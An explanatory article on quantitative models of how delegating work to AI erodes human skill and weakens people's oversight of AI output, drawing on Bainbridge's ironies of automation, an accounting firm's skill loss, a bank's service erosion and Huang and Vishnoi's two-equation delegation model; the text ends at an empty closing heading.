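# Quantitative models of AI delegation, human skill loss and weakening oversight

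## The delegation loop and the models used to study it

Quantitative models of AI delegation are equations and computer simulations that track how handing work to AI changes people's ability to do the work themselves and to check what the AI produces. At least six appeared in 2026. Most of them examine a suspected loop in which people who delegate practise less, lose skill as a result, and then delegate more. Some also track changes in how people check the AI's work. Whether the loop runs to completion, stops partway or never starts depends on the strength of each link and on what counteracts it, which is hard to work out by verbal reasoning alone.

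### The loop

A programmer hands some of her work to an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own. Her delegation is the share of tasks she hands over. She now writes less code, so she gets less of the practice that kept her good at it, and her unaided skill (how well she does the task without AI) starts to decline. The AI hasn't improved, but it looks better next to her own weaker work, so she hands over more, writes even less, and loses more skill.

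Modellers call such a circle of causes a reinforcing loop: a change feeds back to enlarge itself. It works in both directions, since a programmer who practises more finds the AI less tempting. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, from *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), reliance rises whenever AI-assisted work appears to beat independent work. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) adds a cause from outside the loop, which is that people delegate more readily as AI becomes cheaper, faster and more capable. Experiments lend some support to the link between AI use and weaker unaided work, but they do not establish that the loss lasts, as Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues point out in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026).

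Lost skill also affects oversight, which here means checking AI output well enough to catch and correct its errors. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and they treat error detection as partly dependent on the overseer's own capability. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe experienced developers who assume that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

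The link between skill and oversight is looser than the one between practice and skill. People can often recognise a wrong answer to a problem they could not have solved, and software can check some kinds of output outright. Treating skill and oversight as a single quantity in a model means assuming that such cases don't matter much.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the case about supervision using industrial process plants and flight decks, where designers automate whatever they can and leave a human operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

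Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new output level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Operators also take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual. Knowledge of the process fades too, because it develops only through use and feedback. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. This loss of skill might stay hidden until those operators retire.

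Monitoring is no easier, because people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. When a computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors, the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. These problems do not depend on lost skill and would affect even a fully trained overseer.

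Bainbridge described only part of the loop, and without equations. Her operators lost skill because designers had automated the plant, but they did not respond by choosing more automation. At one plant she knew of, the operators switched the process to manual at night unless management was there to stop them. The recent models add the link from low skill back to more delegation, which makes most sense where individuals decide for themselves how much to delegate.

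### What might stop the loop

A balancing loop is a chain of causes and effects that circles back to reduce the original change. *Jay Forrester’s Shock to the System*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the everyday example of a thermostat. The thermostat switches the heating on when a room is cold and off again, usually a little late, when the room has warmed.

Visible AI errors can slow delegation. More delegation exposes people to more mistakes, and people who see an algorithm err tend to lose trust in it sharply. But *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates users who learn how reliable the AI is only when they verify its answers, while unverified use gives them a noisier and more flattering impression. Errors therefore slow delegation less as people stop checking.

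Training rules could also create a balancing loop. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that systems for allocating work track the progress of junior staff and give them tasks at the edge of their ability. A rule creates a balancing loop when a drop in measured skill triggers more practice, whereas a fixed hour of manual work only caps delegation.

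Frigerio and colleagues study a market effect that can slow the loop. AI-assisted outputs resemble one another, so where buyers reward originality, each one is worth less as more people use AI. This may matter much more for short stories than for tax returns. *The Cognitive Divergence* is more pessimistic. It proposes that no part of the loop reverses on its own under current trends, but presents this as a theoretical model. In the equations of Frigerio and colleagues, a population can get stuck only if the effect of skill loss outweighs the falling value of similar work.

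### Stocks, flows and a worked example

The method for working out which loop dominates, system dynamics, grew out of a staffing problem at General Electric. In the mid-1950s, managers there could not explain why their household appliance plants sometimes ran three or four shifts and then, a few years later, laid off half their staff. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had worked on radar controls and early digital computers, asked how the company made its hiring and inventory decisions. He then ruled columns in a notebook for inventories, employees and orders, and worked out week by week what those decisions would produce. Forrester recalled in *The beginning of system dynamics* that the company's own rules could make employment swing even if incoming orders stayed constant. The System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System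 Dynamics* treats these hand calculations as the start of the field, and Forrester's *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) as its first book. Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, describe the field's purpose as making causal feedback mathematically explicit.

The number of employees in Forrester's notebook is a stock, a quantity that accumulates and can be measured at a given moment. Hiring per week is a flow, the rate at which a stock rises or falls. In the delegation loop, the programmer's skill is a stock, with learning as its inflow and forgetting as its outflow. Stocks take time to drain, so her work may look fine for months after she starts forgetting faster than she learns.

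A small example shows how the arithmetic goes. Let S be skill and D delegation, both between 0 and 1, and suppose that each month

- learning adds 0.1 × (1 − S) × (1 − D)
- forgetting removes 0.1 × S × D

Learning depends on how much work she still does herself and how much she has left to learn. Forgetting depends on how much she hands over and how much skill she has to lose. The rate of 0.1 is invented. In this example, delegation is fixed at 0.4 and she starts at full skill.

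| Month | Skill at start | Learning | Forgetting | Skill at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.960 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.924 |
| 3 | 0.924 | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.892 |
| 12 | 0.726 | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.713 |
| 24 | 0.635 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.632 |
| Eventually | 0.600 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.600 |

Learning minus forgetting is 0.1 × (1 − D − S), which is zero when S equals 1 − D, or 0.6 here. This is an equilibrium, a state in which the two flows cancel and her skill stays constant. It is stable, meaning that small disturbances die out, because the distance to 0.6 shrinks by a tenth every month whether she starts above or below it. If she gives up AI altogether, the equilibrium moves back to 1 and her skill rises towards it at the same rate. With fixed delegation, then, her skill loss is limited and reversible.

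Frigerio and colleagues derive the same formula for the average skill of a population, with D as the share of people using AI, as does Lambiotte (2026) in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*. Huang and Vishnoi start from a different skill equation but also get an equilibrium of 0.6 when learning and decay are equally strong. If decay is twice as strong as learning, their equilibrium drops to about 0.43.

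### When delegation responds to skill

A programmer who has lost two fifths of her skill is unlikely to keep delegating exactly 40% of her work. If she moves to 50%, her equilibrium skill level drops to 0.5, and by the time she gets near it she may be delegating 60%. Someone who still outperforms the AI may instead delegate less, which raises her equilibrium.

Once delegation responds like this, Huang and Vishnoi find two stable equilibria under the same conditions (bistability) instead of one: high skill with almost no delegation, and almost no skill with near-total delegation. The starting point determines which one a person reaches, so two equally skilled programmers with slightly different habits can end up at opposite extremes.

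A tipping point is a threshold past which a system moves to a different equilibrium. Frigerio and colleagues give an example in which unaided work at full skill is worth 1 and the benefit of using AI rises slowly from a low level. Few people use AI until the benefit reaches about 0.925, when most of the population switches to it. Lowering the benefit to 0.9 does not bring them back, because they have lost their skills. They return only when it falls to about 0.325. This is an example of hysteresis, in which reversing a change requires pushing conditions back past the point where the change happened. Lambiotte infers that a temporary period of low AI prices could leave a population relying on AI after prices rise again.

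People can still relearn in these models if conditions change enough, but in *The enrichment paradox* (2026) a person who has lost all skill cannot, even if the AI disappears. The difference comes from one term. In the worked example, a person with no skill learns fastest because they have the most to learn. *The enrichment paradox* also makes learning proportional to the skill a person already has, so someone with no skill learns nothing. Deciding which assumption is closer to the truth requires evidence about how people relearn.

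### Three families of model

The worked example is a stock-and-flow model, which tracks a few totals or averages and the feedback between them. Such models take little computing power to run, so a modeller can add more feedback loops, for training budgets or hiring, and try many settings. However, they leave out differences between people.

An agent-based model is a simulation that follows many individuals, each with their own state and rules. Frigerio and colleagues used one to examine how skill is distributed among individuals when the average is about 0.6. They simulated 3,000 people, about 40% of them using AI at any time, and varied how fast skill responds to practice and disuse. Average skill stayed close to 0.6 throughout. When skill changed slowly, people switched between working alone and using AI many times before it could adjust, so nearly everyone was close to the average. When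 skill changed quickly, the population split into people with nearly full skill and people with nearly none. This difference would matter a lot to an employer looking for someone to check the AI's work.

Rahmandad and Sterman (2007), in *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, write that that level of detail lengthens computing time, makes it harder to trace a result to its cause, and leaves less effort for modeling the rest of the system. For example, a population model that represents every person separately might take birth rates as given, while a less detailed one might let them respond to food and health care.

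Compartmental models come from epidemiology. They track how many people are in each category and the rates at which people move between categories. *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (2026) divides users into uncoupled, coupled and persistently dependent groups. Such models represent how a habit spreads from person to person, but they leave out differences between people in the same category. In the standard version, this includes how long each person has been there, so somebody dependent for a month is as likely to recover as somebody dependent for ten years. That assumption is awkward when the subject is skill that fades with time. The families of models overlap, since a compartment is itself a stock of people.

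### Three uses of a model

Explaining a mechanism is the least demanding use of a model. The model only has to show that certain causes are enough to produce a certain pattern, as Forrester's notebook did for layoffs. The models in Biswas and in Huang and Vishnoi mainly serve this purpose, though both works also examine possible remedies. A good explanation should still hold when the assumptions that lack evidence are changed. Even then, the mechanism may be too weak to matter in a real workplace.

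Comparing policies is more demanding, because the ranking of the options has to hold across the plausible settings. Forrester compared urban policies in *Urban Dynamics*, which argued that building low-cost housing deepened urban poverty by taking up land where jobs could have been while drawing in people who needed jobs. A model that matches the past can still mislead about the effects of a policy. Rahmandad and Sterman fitted a simpler compartmental model to epidemics simulated by an agent-based model, which stood in for the real world. The fit was usually close, but they warn that the two models may respond differently to the same intervention. They also recount a dispute over smallpox in which one model favoured mass vaccination and others favoured vaccinating the contacts of the sick. The compartmental modellers closely reproduced one rival model's results by putting its settings into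 their own equations, which suggests that the disagreement came from the settings rather than the type of model.

To forecast how much skill people will lose, and by when, modellers must calibrate a model, which means choosing numerical settings that make its output match data. The data must also be able to single out one value for each setting, or one model among rivals, a property called identifiability. The worked example lacks this property if the only data come from a single survey taken after skill has settled, because a monthly rate of 0.01 for both learning and forgetting leads to the same 0.6 as a rate of 0.1. Yet half the loss happens within seven months at 0.1 and takes nearly six years at 0.01. An employer could find out which rate applies only by measuring the same people repeatedly, starting before their skill has settled.

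## Skill loss in an accounting firm and falling service quality in a bank

In 2015 an accounting firm in Northern Europe switched off a program that had handled its clients' fixed-asset accounting for seven years, and several of its accountants found that they could no longer do the work. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs what happened and diagrams the causes as a set of feedback loops. The software was not a language model, but the case shows most of the delegation loop in a real workplace, including the decline in checking.

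### What the software did

Fixed assets are things a company keeps for years, such as buildings, machinery and cars. Accountants spread the cost of each one over its useful life, a practice called depreciation. In this firm's country, the accounting rules and the tax rules can produce different depreciation figures, so someone has to track the difference every year, or it grows and becomes hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, and accountants learn the job mainly by doing it.

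From 2008 the accountants entered purchase prices and depreciation methods, and the program did the rest. It produced a report laid out like the tax office's form, and its vendor updated it whenever the law changed. It also supplied answers to questions that the tax office might ask, which one accountant pasted into her replies. The program included explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at them. The firm appointed one person to attend outside training and teach the others. Nobody tested whether the others had learned anything, and one of them recalled not paying attention because the software already applied the rules.

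Their trust was understandable, because the program worked and the tax office, which had often sent queries, sent fewer and fewer. Visible errors can slow delegation, but there were hardly any in this case.

Managers then moved the whole firm to one central system, which had no functions for fixed assets. They had not realised how much the accountants relied on the old program. The accountants went back to spreadsheets, and the colleague with the outside training soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences, because the old program had done it automatically and some accountants hadn't known the step existed. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's vendor.

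The accountants did regain skills, with clear improvement by mid-2017, about two years after the switch. The firm made training compulsory and ran workshops on example cases, while the accountants worked out the program's logic from old client records.

### From interviews to a diagram

The researchers discovered the skill loss by accident in November 2016. They were asking the firm's staff about automation when three experienced accountants mentioned that they were struggling without the program. By 2020 the team had held 25 interviews with 16 people: 13 from the firm, two from the vendor and one from a national accounting association. Only four of the 16 had experienced the skill loss themselves.

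Two of the researchers labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into broader concepts. Copying the program's figures directly onto the tax form, for example, counted as reliance on automation. Carefully checking a report before sending it counted as "mindful conduction", their term for staying aware of the steps in a task, keeping one's knowledge current and assessing the results. The whole team then drew possible cause-and-effect diagrams and tested them against the transcripts. They based the final diagram on "shifting the burden", a template from the management writer Peter Senge in which a quick fix for a problem weakens the slower cure.

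A causal loop diagram consists of variables joined by arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means an increase in the first variable raises the second, other things being equal, and a minus sign means it lowers the second. A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs and balancing if it has an odd number. The accounting diagram has four loops.

| Loop | Path | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness | burden → (+) mindful work → (+) skill → (−) burden | Balancing |
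| Reliance | burden → (+) reliance → (−) burden | Balancing |
| Individual skill erosion | reliance → (+) worker's complacency → (−) mindful work → (+) skill → (−) burden → (+) reliance | Reinforcing |
| Organisational skill erosion | reliance → (+) firm's performance → (+) firm's complacency → (−) enforcement of training → (+) mindful work → (+) skill → (−) burden → (+) reliance | Reinforcing |

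Both balancing loops make a burdensome task easier. An accountant who works through difficult cases attentively slowly gets better at them, while the program makes her work easier immediately. Once she relies on it and nothing goes wrong, she stops worrying about what it does and pays less attention. Her skill then declines, so the task would be harder for her to do alone, and the program becomes even more attractive.

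The firm went through a similar process. Automation freed up staff time, so performance improved and managers saw no reason to insist on training. Outside pressure can counteract this, for instance when a profession or the public demands that practitioners stay competent, but it didn't here.

### What the diagram leaves open

In the interviews, several accountants described paying less attention and then being unable to do the work. The interviews give much weaker support for the arrow from lost skill back to greater reliance, because the firm had handed over most of the task in 2008, before anybody's skill had declined. The best evidence for that arrow is that, after the switch, the accountants pleaded for the new system to include automatic functions for fixed assets. They may have wanted these functions because they had lost their skills, or because the manual work was tedious, as it had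 been before 2008.

"Skill erosion" can also mean that someone never acquired a skill. Two of the affected accountants had joined around the time the program arrived and had never learned the finer points. In stock-and-flow terms, their stock of skill stayed low because the inflow from learning was small, while a veteran's stock shrank through forgetting. A firm that treats both as forgetting might offer refresher courses to people who need to learn the subject for the first time.

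Accountants in two other firms recognised the mechanism when Rinta-Kahila and colleagues showed them the diagram, which is weak evidence for it. The researchers acknowledge that they relied on people's recollections and cannot say precisely when skills eroded.

The arrows in the diagram have no numbers, so more interviews would not reveal whether the reinforcing loops outweigh the balancing ones. Suppose that each point of lost skill leads, after one trip around the loop, to a further loss of g points. The diagram is the same for every value of g, but the total loss from an initial loss of one point is 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g) as long as g is below 1. The total is two points if g is 0.5 and ten if g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the loss keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it.

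Even the sign of an effect can differ between workplaces. Hong, Liu and Wang (2026) interviewed 16 early-career technology workers in China and drew a loop in which a heavier workload makes people view AI less favorably and rely on it less. In the accounting diagram, a heavier burden increases reliance. Both could be right, since a programmer whose boss assigns more tasks after every efficiency gain is in a different position from an accountant whose software takes a chore away.

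### A bank's lending centre

Oliva and Sterman (2001), in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, put numbers on a diagram of this kind. They modelled the erosion of service quality in a consumer lending centre at a large British bank.

When orders outpace staff, employees can work longer hours or spend less time on each order. Spending less time is tempting because it works immediately and customers can't easily see what they are missing. The model also includes a standard, the time employees think an order should take. They base it partly on how long they have recently spent on orders, so cutting time during a busy spell can lower the standard.

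Suppose, with invented numbers, that the standard is 60 minutes per order and a surge leaves time for only 50. If the standard falls by a tenth of the remaining gap each week, it will be about 53.5 minutes after ten weeks. When the surge ends, employees have time to spend 60 minutes again, but they now consider 53.5 sufficient. The centre also appears to need fewer people than before. If managers cut staff accordingly, the next surge will start from the lower standard.

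Oliva and Sterman set the model's numbers by statistically fitting equations to the bank's records and drawing on interviews, observation and archives. Employees' standard for service can't be measured directly, but it affects what a bank can record. Employees who return to longer service as soon as a backlog clears were only hurrying, while those who don't have probably lowered their standard. At the lending centre, the estimated standard fell under pressure and did not rise again when the pressure eased. In the calibrated simulation, temporary staff shortages were therefore enough to lower service permanently and lose the bank revenue.

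The word "permanently" calls for some caution, because over a short period a standard that never recovers looks much like one that takes several years to recover. The model still gives a much more specific account than the accounting diagram can, because it includes the speed of the decline and a difference between the effects of falling and rising pressure, both of which further data could contradict.

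Checks on AI output could deteriorate in the same way even if reviewers lose no skill. A reviewer who skims during a busy week may come to think of skimming as a proper review, and reviewers will often be busy in an organisation whose delegation grows faster than its controls. One of the accountants said she had checked the program's output only approximately. A model in which oversight depends only on skill would not include this kind of decline.

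### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, describe a more general pattern that they call the capability trap. They drew it from more than a dozen case studies in industries including semiconductors, oil and cars. In their model, capability is a stock that determines how much an hour of work produces. Time spent on maintenance, training and improvement builds it up, and it wears away if neglected. An organisation under pressure can shift that time to production, which raises output at once but causes capability to decline slowly.

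For example, suppose a team works 40 hours a week, with 36 on production and 4 on upkeep, and produces 36 units. It moves the upkeep hours to production, and output rises to 40. If capability then falls by 2% a month, output stays above 36 for six months and drops below it in the seventh. Total output over the year is slightly lower than if the team had changed nothing, and monthly output keeps falling after that. These numbers are also invented, but they show why a manager who reviews the decision after one or two quarters would conclude that it had worked.

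The trap becomes a reinforcing loop when managers respond to the eventual decline by demanding still more production. Repenning and Sterman argue that managers often misread the evidence. In their example, managers need six more hours of productive work a week from each employee, so they pressure the staff. Employees find two hours by cutting breaks and other slack, and four by cutting training and improvement. The managers see all six hours and conclude that people had been slacking, so they overestimate the benefit of pressure by a factor of three. When capability later declines, they apply more pressure.

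The same loop can also produce improvement. Repenning and Sterman's *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (2002) compares two initiatives at an American carmaker's electronics division. One cut the average time to manufacture a product from about fifteen days to less than one. The other, meant to speed up product development, largely failed because engineers had to learn new tools on top of their usual work and abandoned much of the new process to meet their deadlines. The same executive led both initiatives, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to leadership.

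Managers can fall into a similar trap when they set workloads. Rahmandad and Repenning (2016), in *Capability Erosion Dynamics*, studied two software organisations whose capabilities diverged despite similar technology and settings. In their simulation, well-meaning managers gradually adjust the workload to find the best level and end up overloading their staff. A small increase looks like a success if its benefits appear before its harms.

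It is less clear how far the pattern extends. *The Capability Trap*, a conference abstract, suggests that it also explains failures in American health care and the collapse of a bridge in Minneapolis, but the original theory came from maintenance and process improvement in manufacturing.

The accounting firm resembles these cases in that it let training lapse and benefited at first. But in the capability trap, performance eventually suffers, so managers learn that something is wrong, even if they blame the wrong cause. At the accounting firm, the program kept performance high regardless of how much the accountants knew. While reliable automation is running, it can therefore hide a loss of skill from managers who monitor only the quality of finished work.

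### Turning the accounting diagram into a calibrated model

The lending centre had records directly relevant to the behaviour its model describes, but the accounting firm had never measured its accountants' skill at managing fixed assets. Calibrating a model would require such a measurement. For instance, each accountant could solve a few depreciation cases without the program every three months. The cases would have to change with the law, because an accountant who remembers the old rules perfectly can still get the answer wrong.

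Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest an easier approach, which is to assess how mindfully people work and predict their skill from that. This could give a manager a useful early warning, but it would not help to calibrate the diagram because it assumes the link from mindful work to skill that the data are needed to test.

Reliance is easier to measure. The program could log how often accountants opened its explanations or changed a suggested reply before sending it. *From challenges to opportunities* (Ðula, Berberena and colleagues, 2024) links workload to reliance in a simulation of an office worker with a backlog of tasks. The worker turns to an automated agent when she has more to do than she can or wants to handle, and her trust in the agent affects how much she uses it. A modeller could borrow this link and add skill, which the model's feedback loops do not include, by making unaided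 tasks take longer as practice declines.

Complacency is harder to measure. Ðula and colleagues give some of their psychological variables values between 0 and 1, which makes a simulation possible, but doing so provides no way to find out whether a particular accountant's complacency is 0.4 or 0.7.

Even good measurements would not have separated the worker's loop from the firm's, because everyone at this firm lost the program in the same reorganisation. A researcher would need some teams with compulsory training and others without it. The speed of forgetting would also be hard to estimate. Economists have estimated it from the production records of whole factories, but a firm with four affected accountants has no comparable data.

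With so little data, a modeller would have to simplify. She could replace complacency and mindful work with a single direct link from reliance to skill, and treat the firm's training policy as a fixed number. That would leave two variables, a person's skill and how much they delegate, both of which can be measured.

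## Two equations for one person who delegates

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), also circulated as *The Geometry of Learning Under AI Delegation*, models one person doing a long run of similar tasks. The model has only two variables, skill and delegation. She does each task herself or hands it to AI, sees how good the result was, and shifts towards whichever method produces better work. She isn't rewarded for laziness or misled about the AI, yet she can still end up with almost no skill and worse results than if she had never used it.

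### The equations

Her skill is θ, her delegation is p (S and D in the earlier worked example), and the AI's skill is θₐ. All three lie between 0 and 1, and θₐ stays constant. The error on a task is the squared distance from perfect work, which is (1 − θ)² when she does the task and (1 − θₐ)² when the AI does. A programmer with skill 0.5 has an error of 0.25, and an AI with skill 0.8 has an error of 0.04. Squaring makes rare, severe failures count heavily. An AI that does 99% of tasks perfectly and gets nothing right on the rest has the same average error as an AI with a steady skill of 0.9, so the two are equivalent in the model.

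Skill and delegation change at these rates:

- skill: θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]
- delegation: κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

The square bracket in the skill equation contains the same learning term, (1 − p)(1 − θ), and forgetting term, pθ, as the earlier example. The new parameter is Δ, which sets how strong forgetting is relative to learning.

The factor θ(1 − θ) in front is new. It keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows all change near either end, so beginners learn slowly. Without AI, skill takes about 3.1 of the model's time units to rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and about 5.6 to rise from 0.01 to 0.5. The factor comes from a family of equations common in learning theory and evolutionary dynamics, not from measurements of people practising.

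In the delegation equation, the bracket compares her error with the AI's. Delegation rises when the AI is better than she is and falls when it is worse, and it changes faster when the gap is wider. The parameter κ sets how quickly she changes her habits relative to how quickly she learns. The factor p(1 − p) keeps delegation between 0 and 1, but it is zero at both extremes, so someone who delegates nothing or everything stays there.

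### Fixed delegation

Suppose her employer sets p and she can't change it. Her skill settles where the bracket in the skill equation is zero:

θ = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

With Δ = 2, her skill settles at 0.82 if she delegates a tenth of her work and at 0.33 if she delegates half. As in the earlier example, there is only one stable skill level for each share delegated and the loss is reversible, so forgetting alone does not trap anyone at a low skill level.

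### Two end states and a saddle

Now let her choose. Unless she delegates nothing or everything, her delegation can only stop changing when her skill equals the AI's, because otherwise one method beats the other. Her skill can only stay at that value if she delegates exactly the amount that holds it there. Putting θ = θₐ into the formula above and solving for p gives

p = (1 − θₐ) / (1 − (1 − Δ)θₐ)

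With Δ = 2, this falls from 0.5/1.5 (about 0.33) when the AI's skill is 0.5 to 0.1/1.9 (about 0.05) when its skill is 0.9.

She is unlikely to stay at this balance point. If she gets slightly worse than the AI, she delegates more and loses more skill, and the reverse happens if she gets slightly better. The point is a saddle, meaning that most small disturbances grow but those along one particular line die out. For example, she recovers from a small drop in skill if her delegation drops by just the right amount at the same time.

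Away from the saddle, she ends up in one of two stable states, full skill with no delegation or no skill with full delegation. "No skill" is partly a matter of scaling, because skill in the general equations decays to a default level, which Huang and Vishnoi set to zero for convenience. Zero could stand for whatever an untrained adult can do.

The table follows three programmers who all start with skill 0.4 when the AI's skill is 0.5. It uses the paper's default settings, Δ = 2 and κ = 3, and an integration step of half a time unit.

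| Step | Skill (starts at 15% delegation) | Delegation | Skill (starts at 30% delegation) | Delegation | Skill (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.84 | under 0.01 | 0.12 | over 0.99 | 0.90 |

After four steps, both programmers who use AI are more skilled than when they started, and both delegate more. But the first has already overtaken the AI and is about to stop using it, while the second has delegated so much that her skill is about to fall. An employer who tested them only at this point would see that both had improved, but not that one was about to get worse.

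### The dividing curve

A curve separates the starting points that lead to high skill from those that lead to low skill. It passes through the saddle and rises from no skill and no delegation to full skill and full delegation, so a more skilled person can safely delegate more. At the default settings, a person with skill 0.5 can start with delegation of up to 0.33 and still end up with high skill. At skill 0.2 the limit is about 0.07, which is why Huang and Vishnoi consider early access to strong AI especially risky for learners.

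Better AI lowers the whole curve. A learner has to become more skilled before she outperforms the AI, and until then her delegation keeps rising. Maintaining that higher skill also takes more practice, so she can delegate less if she is to reach it. Huang and Vishnoi prove that for anyone who delegates at all, some imperfect AI is skilled enough to put her on the low-skill side.

Faster forgetting also lowers the curve. The effect of κ depends on whether the person is better or worse than the AI. People who are worse than the AI are more at risk if they change their habits quickly, because they move to the AI before they have had time to learn. Changing quickly helps people who are better than the AI, because they stop using it before they lose much skill.

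### Better results early, worse results later

Huang and Vishnoi prove that if a person starts out worse than an imperfect AI and delegates some but not all of her work to it, her results will eventually become worse than they would have been without AI, and stay worse.

The proof compares a person who never uses AI with a counterpart who does. The person who never uses it is always at least as skilled. She keeps improving without AI, so she eventually overtakes it. From then on, her work is better than both the AI's and her counterpart's unaided work, and therefore better than any mixture of the two.

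In the table, the programmer who starts at 30% delegation initially has an average error of 0.33, against 0.36 without AI. She loses this advantage by the end of the first step, and after 20 steps her error is 0.25, against 0.01 without AI. The theorem also covers the programmer who starts at 15%. She is behind too after 20 steps, with an error of 0.03, but her gap closes with time as she approaches full skill.

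How long the early benefit lasts depends heavily on the AI's skill. The benefit has to end by the time the person would have overtaken the AI by working without it. Starting from skill 0.4, overtaking the AI takes 0.7 time units if its skill is 0.5, about 11 if it is 0.9, and about 103 if it is 0.99. The model's time unit has no specified length. If it is a month, 103 units is more than eight years. If it is a year, the theorem still holds, but the person would die before the loss appeared.

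### Which assumptions matter

Huang and Vishnoi relax many of their assumptions, and the two end states survive nearly every time.

In a variant of the model, the AI's skill grows along an S-shaped path towards 1 instead of staying constant. The dividing curve then sinks while people are still learning, and it can pass below someone who began on the safe side. Assuming constant AI skill was therefore, if anything, optimistic.

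In an extension of the model, people also learn from AI output, which pulls their skill towards the AI's level with strength β. The low-skill state rises from zero to βθₐ/(β + Δ). With β = 1, Δ = 2 and an AI skill θₐ of 0.9, that is 0.3, which may be a meaningful improvement. But it is always below the AI's level, so the person still has no reason to stop delegating. The same pull lowers the skill of anyone better than the AI. This extension doesn't cover a good tutor, whose explanations could make a person's own practice more effective and take her past the tutor's level.

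Another extension gives the person two skills that fade at different rates. Two similar learners can still end up at opposite extremes. Both skills serve the same task, so the model leaves out any benefit from using them elsewhere, such as in reviewing a colleague's work.

In the basic model, she compares only today's errors and ignores how delegating will affect her skill. Huang and Vishnoi treat foresight as a remedy and model it as a forward-looking penalty on delegation. Economists usually start by assuming that people plan ahead, which can change the outcome considerably.

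The delegation rule also requires her to know how good she and the AI are. Random noise in that judgement blurs the dividing curve but leaves it in roughly the same place. Overestimating the AI enlarges the low-skill region, because she keeps delegating after she has become better than it.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) casts more doubt on the rule itself. In its experiment, 240 people accepted or rejected a simulated AI's work on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Participants revised their beliefs about the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but at about half the rate prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Their reliance on the AI depended more on these beliefs than on confidence in their own ability. In the equations, losing skill leads to more delegation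 because the person notices her own work has got worse. If people mostly respond to their opinion of the AI, that link is weaker than the equations imply. Each participant made only 30 decisions, so the experiment can't show what happens to their skill.

The participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher after one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. A programmer could therefore start delegating work that the AI does badly after it impressed her at something else. A model with a single task cannot represent this carryover.

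### When the AI is as good as the best human

Much of the argument depends on the person being able to reach perfect skill and so overtake any imperfect AI. If the AI's skill is 1, everyone who delegates at all ends up with no skill, and nobody makes any errors. By the model's measure, this outcome is as good as full skill without AI.

The same holds approximately for an AI that falls just short. The long-run error in the low-skill state is (1 − θₐ)², which is 0.25 for an AI with skill 0.5, 0.01 for one with skill 0.9 and 0.0001 for one with skill 0.99. So better AI puts more people in the low-skill state but reduces the long-run error there, and anyone who cites the first result as a warning ought to mention the second.

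There are still good reasons to care about lost skill, though the error measure doesn't capture most of them. For example, the AI may not always be available. If its skill is 0.99 and it is unavailable for 1% of tasks, a person with no skill has an error of 1 on those tasks. This adds 0.01 to her average error, a hundred times as much as the AI's own mistakes add. She may also need the skill to check the AI's output, a need the basic model leaves out.

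The case for preserving skill is stronger when the quality of AI-assisted work depends on the user. Huang and Vishnoi give the example of writing a paper, where a skilled user writes better prompts and revises the output. In an extension, they make the quality of assisted work a weighted average of the user's skill and the AI's, so losing skill makes the work worse even with a perfect AI. With equal weights and an AI skill of 1, a user with no skill produces work of quality 0.5, for an error of 0.25. She still drifts to that low-skill state, because her assisted work is better than her unaided work at every skill level below 1.

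An average of human and AI performance can't exceed the better of the two, so this extension still rules out a team that outperforms both members. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, looked for such teams in a simulation with three patterns of reliance. They found none, even when they removed skill loss from the model. Joint work beat the better of the two only when they added a term that let human skill contribute to the assisted output. They assumed this contribution, so the result doesn't show how often real teams work this way. It does suggest that an employer who pays for regular practice without AI should also give people a way to use their skill when they work with AI.

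### Remedies and tests

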